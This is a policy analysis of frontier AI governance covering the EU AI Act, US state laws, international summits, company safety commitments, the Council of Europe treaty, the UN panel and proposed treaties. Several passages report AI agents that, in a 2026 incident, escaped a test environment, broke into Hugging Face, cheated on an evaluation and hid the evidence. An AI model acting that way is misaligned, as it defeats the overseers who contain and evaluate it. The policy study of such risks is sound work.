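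CSIS argues that the American and European rules developed together. The states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, before the EU had agreed on its own figure. Many people also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, and then chaired a working group for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report that preceded SB 53. The same few developers lobbied legislators in both Europe and the United States.

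The details also indicate that California's legislators were probably not working from the European text. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which went beyond anything the EU's negotiators had considered. SB 53 is much milder, but it is more explicit than the AI Act about models used only inside a company. The state laws also define catastrophes narrowly, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

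The states' higher compute threshold also covers fewer models. In May 2026, CSIS used public estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU presumes that all of these pose systemic risk, whereas the states' criteria would cover only the first three. Both groups may be larger, because developers often do not disclose how much compute they use. Penalties differ even more. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act.

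There is clear evidence that American states copy one another's AI laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois act as substantially modelled on those of California and New York. Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators in California and New York had considered mandatory outside checks but dropped them. The EU's Code normally requires a different kind of check, an outside evaluation of a model's abilities.

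Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country. An American company may therefore change its practices nationwide because of California or Illinois law rather than EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that Californian rules could spread in this way.

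South Korea's law is more likely to have borrowed from the EU. It puts extra duties on AI in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes large foreign providers appoint a representative in the country. The AI Act has close parallels to all of these rules. But South Korean legislators began working on AI bills before the EU finished its law. They adopted no list of banned practices, and the government chose the American compute threshold over the European one. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The similarities suggest European influence but don't show how much there was.

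Japan followed the EU on data protection but chose a different approach for AI. Its AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but provides no penalties. AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026), an unofficial newsletter, calls this a deliberate departure from the EU's approach and a possible model for other Asian countries. The EU therefore appears to have influenced legislatures less on AI than on data protection. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* quotes *Politico* as saying "only a couple of countries" had followed the EU's lead.

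### Why the effect may be weaker for frontier AI

A toy manufacturer that sells in Europe has a reason to make all its toys to EU standards, because a second production line costs money. An AI company can train one model and choose which countries can use it. Excluding foreign nationals was too difficult for Anthropic, but excluding a whole region is much easier, as Apple's decision shows. Withholding a model from Europe also loses the developer little business if it planned to offer the model to only a few dozen organisations. This applies to some of the most dangerous models, whose developers have already chosen to limit access.

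The Brussels effect also depends on companies selling their models in the EU, and a company that keeps a model for its own use has no market access to lose. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues, as Apollo Research does, that the AI Act may still cover such models, but the company would then be under a legal duty rather than market pressure.

The EU used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, which also made the law harder to copy. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected those rules to be the most influential part of the Act, partly because the EU would have moved first. For now, a legislature copying them has no finished standards to consult and no results to study, and companies have little reason to redesign their products worldwide before the duties start in Europe. The EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models, so the delay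 does much less to weaken the case for copying those.

### The pull of the European market

The large AI companies have still stayed in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU accounted for at least 15% of the global AI market. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and 15% of its sales in the EU would earn €3 billion a year there. If it left, its lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine of €600 million after about ten weeks. GovAI's data suggest that companies reason this way, since delays became less common as the companies matured and regulators clarified how data-protection law applied to language models.

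Market access is therefore a strong reason to comply in Europe, but its effect on a company's conduct elsewhere depends on the duty. It probably leads companies to secure a model's parameters and test seriously before release everywhere, because a second, less careful process would save little. Companies can switch off safeguards that reduce what a product can do when they sell it outside the EU, so market access probably does not affect the use of those safeguards there. Even a company that follows the Code everywhere can stop doing so outside Europe at any time, unless a government there prevents it through its own law or an international agreement.

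## The international commitments that already exist

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a series of international documents on frontier AI. Almost all of them are voluntary, and the only treaty is not yet in force.

| Instrument | Who joined | Legally binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 governments and the EU | No | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Companies that choose to | No | Companies report on themselves |
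| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 governments and the EU | No | Nobody |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | No | Nobody officially |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | 20 countries and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | On states, once in force | National bodies and a conference of the parties |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Nobody |
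| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries | No | Nobody |

### Four summits

The UK hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 28 governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. Both the United States and China were among them. The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but took on no specific duties.

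Four leading developers made a more concrete promise at Bletchley, which was to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that covered innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU committed to agreeing on *risk thresholds*, the points at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. Their examples included models that could help terrorists develop chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further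 developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that China did not sign the ministers' statement. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and the statement dealt largely with access to AI, jobs and energy use. President Macron also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI at the summit. About 60 countries signed the statement, including China and India, but the United States and the UK refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned in Paris against excessive regulation, so the two governments had different reasons for refusing.

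India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 went further in the same direction. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives to spread the benefits of AI. Developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. The testing has some bearing on safety, because safeguards often work less well outside English, but neither promise addresses when a company should hold a model back.

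This change of emphasis is defensible, because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and are more interested in how their own hospitals and schools can use the technology. They have little reason to attend a summit devoted to catastrophic risk. However, a long list of signatures on a text that requires so little is weak evidence that the signatories agree about safety.

### What companies promised in Seoul

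Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included the large American developers, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver from South Korea and Zhipu from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more companies joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the twenty.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the commitments' procedure at length. A company assesses the risks of its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company must not develop or release the model. It must also keep investing in its ability to test models, and it must publish a safety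 framework that sets all of this out.

Suppose a company sets a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If tests show that a new model is close to this level, the company might offer it only to selected customers and monitor how they use it. If the company concludes that this would not be enough, it has promised to stop.

The last promise goes further than most laws on frontier AI. But as under the EU's Code of Practice, the company sets the thresholds itself, and no government has to approve its decisions. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would make such commitments mandatory, and the government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

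### Did the companies keep their promises?

The easiest promise to check is that the signatories would publish a framework by the Paris summit. Twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts all eight as having broken their promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and companies from four other countries. Mistral AI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework too.

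The quality of the published frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve on 65 weighted criteria, using practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power as a guide. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, though the researchers, who work at SaferAI, accept that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept them.

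The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit that tracks the Seoul commitments, also found that companies had fallen short, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, hacking and deceptive models. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reproduces the non-profit's press release.

Both exercises assess what companies have written, and a company can have an excellent framework and ignore it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers three ways for an outside reviewer to check a company's conduct:

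- grade the company directly against the promises in its framework
- turn each promise into *controls*, which are specific steps that a reviewer can check, as auditors do in finance
- rate how well developed the company's processes are

The first method leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. A promise to protect a model "adequately", for example, could mean almost anything. A control might instead require two employees to approve every copy of the model's parameters, which a reviewer could verify from the records. Staff would also find such a rule easier to follow. But the company, or a firm it hires, would normally write the controls, so it could choose ones it already meets.

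Some evidence suggests that larger companies do better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a separate set of promises, made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 66%. The Forum publishes technical reports that help companies comply, and its members have more staff to document what they do. All six had also published Seoul frameworks.

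OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks before their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. These incidents do not show that the companies broke their commitments, because each had promised to keep risks below thresholds it chose itself. A company that never set a threshold for agents escaping from a test may have kept every promise. The incidents are better evidence that a company can comply and still cause the kind of harm the commitments were meant to prevent.

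### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It is named after Hiroshima, where Japan hosted the group's summit that year. Its eleven actions include testing models for risks before and after release, protecting them against theft, sharing information about incidents and marking AI-made content. Companies may adopt the code wherever they are based, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

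The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Because they all answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than safety frameworks. The OECD does not verify the answers, so readers learn about gaps from the scheme only if companies report them.

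Japan promotes the code as a way to connect different countries' rules. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, described a comparison of the code with a Southeast Asian framework for advanced models, which found far more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys, however, told the meeting that his company had tried to use AI to match requirements across several sets of rules, but the same word often required different work. "Transparency" in a technical standard might mean that a company can explain its model's output, while in the AI Act it can mean that the company keeps logs and other evidence. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is an automatic transcript of the meeting.

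### The network of AI safety institutes

The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration also agreed to connect their publicly funded AI safety institutes, so that researchers in different countries could use compatible tests. The resulting network started work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

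The members have tested models together several times. In the first trial, institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The third, in 2025, tested agents, including on whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and hacking.

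These exercises are meant to improve the tests, and no model passes or fails. They are useful groundwork for any future agreement, because two governments that get different results from the same model can't easily agree on whether it has crossed a threshold. But the network cannot demand access to a model. Among its members, the EU has the clearest legal power to demand it, through its AI Office.

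The change of emphasis at the summits has also affected the institutes. In 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in the name of its own. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries. It is separate from the EU, and is neither the European Council nor the Council of the EU. In September 2024 it opened a treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Countries outside Europe may also join the treaty.

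The treaty requires states to follow general principles such as privacy, equality and transparency (Council of Europe, 2024). Each state must have measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use. A state must also consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with those values. The treaty has no compute threshold or separate rules for frontier models, and it leaves penalties to national law.

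The treaty's treatment of private companies was a compromise. A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

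The treaty excludes national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of who carries it out. A private company that builds a surveillance system for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt. The article also describes the vague rule on companies as especially risky because companies develop so much of the technology.

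The treaty's treatment of research is better suited to the incidents of summer 2026 than the AI Act's. The treaty excludes systems not yet available for use, unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Agents that obtain private data from another organisation's servers could plausibly interfere with the right to privacy. A government that wanted to protect its developers could argue that nobody had planned the test that way. It would have a harder case than under the AI Act, whose research exclusion has an exception only for testing in real-world conditions.

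Each state has to set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home. It also has to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any state can leave with a little over three months' notice. A person harmed by a company's AI would normally have to rely on national courts and authorities.

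The treaty is not yet in force. By 23 October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member countries, and the EU does not count towards those three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three would most likely come from signatories such as the UK, Norway and Switzerland. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so if the remaining four ratifications all came on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

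### The United Nations Panel and Dialogue

A 2024 UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven were party to all of them, and Lennon's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* notes that these were all developed countries. The count predates the New Delhi declaration, so it can't be used to describe 2026, although a speaker still cited the figure that July.

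In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two global bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, appointed by the Assembly, who do not represent their governments. It writes a yearly report and shorter briefs on new issues. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where all member states can discuss the Panel's findings, compare rules and share information about serious incidents.

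Both have narrow mandates. The Panel covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It cannot inspect a company or demand documents. But its findings need no approval from the UN, and governments do not go through them line by line as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel.

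The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired a session on safety, said 170 countries attended. She recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. But Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the UN would not impose rules from the top and did not aim to merge national laws into one model.

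The other co-chair, from Costa Rica, proposed a modest programme for the following year, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. The longer-term aim was for countries to recognise each other's tests. By her figures, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so two countries accounted for about 88% of the total. The Dialogue lets the other 191 UN members take part in the discussion but gives them no authority over the companies that build these models. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

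### The Panel's brief on Hugging Face

The Panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, the same day as the leaders' call for international oversight. The brief examines the Hugging Face attack as a possible early case of loss of control. On 23 September, Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

Bengio explained that researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to a loss of control: a *misaligned* goal (one that conflicts with what the developer wants), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents' goal in this case was to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence. To do so, they first had to escape the test environment and reach the internet. The Panel argues that making a model more competent fixes ordinary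 mistakes but can worsen this problem, because a better planner pursues a bad goal more effectively.

The Panel also found failures in ordinary security, including network isolation and the handling of passwords and other credentials. It recommends combining several layers of protection. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* lists some, such as limiting agents' tools, recording and monitoring what they do, and being able to cut them off. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents.

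Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel drew the wrong lesson by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglecting established tools such as legal liability. They also call the Panel opaque. Dignum, a professor at Umeå University, had moderated a discussion at the Dialogue in July, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the UN's work. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a related objection to the Panel's preliminary report that summer, which defines AI with hardly any reference to the people who build it.

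The critics are right that the choice of explanation affects who has to act. A court or regulator can hold OpenAI responsible under familiar rules if the cause was careless security, but punishing one company will not fix the others' models if current training methods tend to produce agents that deceive their developers. Still, the Panel described neglected security as the immediate lesson, and the two explanations are compatible. A company can be liable for running dangerous agents in a badly secured environment whether or not anyone understands why the agents behaved that way.

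### Duties that bind developers across borders today

No international agreement in force places duties specifically on frontier developers. The binding duties that cross borders come from the laws of particular markets, and the EU's are the most extensive. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with Chapter V of the AI Act in all 27 countries, wherever the company is based. Article 55 adds further duties for models that pose systemic risk. South Korea's law also applies to foreign companies, but its fines are much smaller. California's law is domestic, but it applies to the developers of many models used elsewhere.

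Older treaties may not fill the gap. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, for example, requires its parties to make unauthorised access to computers a crime, and the United States and most European countries have joined it. But the offence must be intentional, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company intended a break-in by AI agents it was trying to keep offline.

The Framework Convention would change little for a developer that sells in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. It could matter more in the UK, which has signed the treaty but has no general AI law. If the UK ratifies it, the government will have to declare how it intends to address risks from private companies, including frontier developers.

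## What the proposed international agreements would do

Since 2025, governments, researchers and company leaders have made at least eight proposals that would go beyond the existing voluntary commitments. They range from having countries share test results and warnings to banning the training of any new large model.

| Proposal | What it would control | What triggers it | Who would run it | After a breach |
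|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Testing and incident reports | A new frontier model or a serious incident | The signatories, using existing networks | No penalty |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing before release; common standards | Capability thresholds, not yet defined | Possibly a new international institution | Not specified |
| Canada's technology stability board | Evaluation and monitoring of models | The planned release of a model | A board of governments | Not specified |
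| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks | Not yet defined | G20 governments | Not specified |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Certain uses and behaviours of AI | Crossing a red line | An international body | Enforcement, still to be negotiated |
| Dario Amodei's pacing plan, September and November 2026 | The speed of development | A large gain in capability | National authorities, later coordinated | An authority could block training or release |
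| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Any attempt to build it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Draft treaty by MIRI researchers, November 2025 | Training, chips and some research | Limits on compute and on groups of chips | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions and, in the last resort, force |

### Shared testing and incident reports

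Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The published list of participants included no official EU representatives, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

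The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, which would build on existing frameworks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the tests would concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Results that are not sensitive would go into a public repository in a standard format. Developers promised to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

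Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Clear liability rules could matter more than the testing. If an American company's AI agents damaged a Norwegian hospital's computers today, the hospital might spend years establishing which country's courts and laws applied. Only legislation can settle that question, and so far the governments have promised only to work on it.

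The Paris Call has no sanctions or deadlines, and no authority can order a company to stop a model, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. The French non-profit CeSIA complained that the declaration cannot be enforced. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could get the same worrying test result and one could release its model while the other withheld its own.

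Diario Huarpe compares the planned incident reports to an aircraft's black box. International rules require the country where an airliner crashes to start an investigation, and the countries that built and registered the aircraft can take part. The investigators have the wreckage and the flight recorders that large airliners must carry, and they try to prevent the next accident without assigning blame.

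After an AI incident, the developer usually holds most of the evidence, and no international rule determines what it must record. OpenAI agreed to let in the three outsiders who reviewed the Hugging Face attack. An incident scheme would be much more useful if companies had to keep records of their agents' instructions, tools and decisions, and give those records to investigators.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

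Finland and Norway had begun a more ambitious initiative seven weeks before the Paris meeting, published in full as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

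Published lists of the signatories differ. The Finnish president's list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave a total of 21 countries. Both figures may be correct, because the statement was still open to other leaders. Press lists also disagree about France, but the original list does not include France, the UK, the United States or China.

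The initiative did not create a UN agency, define the thresholds or make testing compulsory anywhere (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, which can't place a legal duty on themselves. For a threshold to take effect, someone would have to test models for the ability in question, and the developer would have to allow the test or report its own result. If a model crossed the threshold, the institution would call a meeting, but the text does not specify what the states could decide there.

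Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A country declares what uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors check the declaration using their own measurements, seals and cameras. If they find a serious discrepancy, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency itself cannot punish anyone.

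Uranium is easier to inspect than software because it is heavy and detectable, and enriching it takes a specialised plant. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which a bomb might be possible. Nobody can give a similar figure for an AI model, and a thief can copy a model's parameters in full without removing the original. The chips used to train models are more like uranium, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones.

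The nuclear system also rests on an unequal bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, at least for the time being, while the others promised never to acquire any. Countries without frontier developers might not accept a similar division for AI, since they expect the technology to bring them medicines and economic growth as well as weapons.

If governments wanted an institution that only assessed evidence, they could copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review published research and report on it without telling governments what to do, much as the UN's new scientific panel does for AI. Assessing the evidence is harder for AI, because companies own most of the evidence about their models, whereas anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere. The IPCC also takes five to seven years to complete a full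 assessment, during which a frontier AI developer might replace its leading model more than ten times.

### Canada's board and Britain's compact

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the financial board in 2009 after the banking crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators meet there to watch for threats to the world's financial system and agree on recommendations. Each year the board lists about 30 banks whose failure could do worldwide damage, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. The board's decisions have no legal force, and its members rely on reviewing one another's progress.

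Canada's plans for the AI version have varied. In September, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This is more detailed work than the Financial Stability Board does, since the board leaves national supervisors to inspect individual banks. By November, Carney was describing a minimum consisting of monitoring methods and shared lessons from incidents, and had discussed a framework with Xi Jinping, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*.

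On 3 December, Solomon said the matter had become more urgent and that "we need to set something up very quickly". Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer whether the board would definitely be created. He spoke days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

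The board is one of the more practical proposals because governments could start it without a treaty and add powers later. The comparison with the financial board is imperfect, though, because every large economy already had bank regulators who could act on that board's advice. Few countries have a regulator with power over frontier models, so there might be no authority to carry out a recommendation to withhold one. Even in banking, governments do not always follow the agreed plans. When Credit Suisse, a bank on the list, was close to failure in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival instead of using the procedure regulators had prepared.

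Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a broader political agreement. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four aims:

- people stay in control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents
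- independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks
- the public benefits from AI, for example in science and medicine

The UK's AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham cited a letter in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. He accepted that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

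The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over the groups that signed the two 2026 declarations. But it works by consensus, and its leaders' statements are not binding. The four aims are broad enough that most governments could accept them without changing anything, so the technical standards may matter more than the compact.

### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. They wanted an agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, because waiting could leave less room to act, according to CoinGeek's *Over 200 leaders, experts demand global 'red lines' for AI use*. CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the appeal, called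 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was among the supporting organisations.

The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments but offered examples. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) describes two kinds. Some would prohibit uses of AI:

- letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons
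- lethal weapons that act without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass for human without saying that they are machines

The others concern what a system can do or how it behaves:

- the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction
- systems that copy themselves or improve significantly without explicit human approval
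- systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control

A government can obey the first list by giving orders to its soldiers and officials and passing ordinary laws for companies. The second list is much harder to apply, because a developer may not know what its model can do until it has built and tested it. The wording could also be disputed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face rather than a power grid, and OpenAI had not meant to let them out, so its lawyers could argue that nobody had "released" an agent capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. A useful treaty would have to cover escapes during testing and define the forbidden ability.

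The organisers suggested combining a clear list of prohibitions with independent checks and an international supervisory body, according to Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії"* (2025). As of December 2026, governments have agreed to none of these measures. Some of the red lines already exist in weaker or narrower forms. The United States and China have agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, but it carries no penalties. The EU's ban on social scoring carries penalties but applies only to the EU market.

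The Paris Call comes closest to one of the harder red lines, because ten developers promised to be able to shut down their models. The Finnish and Norwegian call contains no prohibitions. The campaign's main achievement so far may be giving governments a list to debate, which they will need if they ever negotiate a ban.

### Slowing the frontier

A red line does not limit how fast companies approach it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that investing more in safety was no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

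He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Within six to twelve months, he warned, more powerful agents with bad goals could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, in his view, if researchers used it to study current models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

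1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

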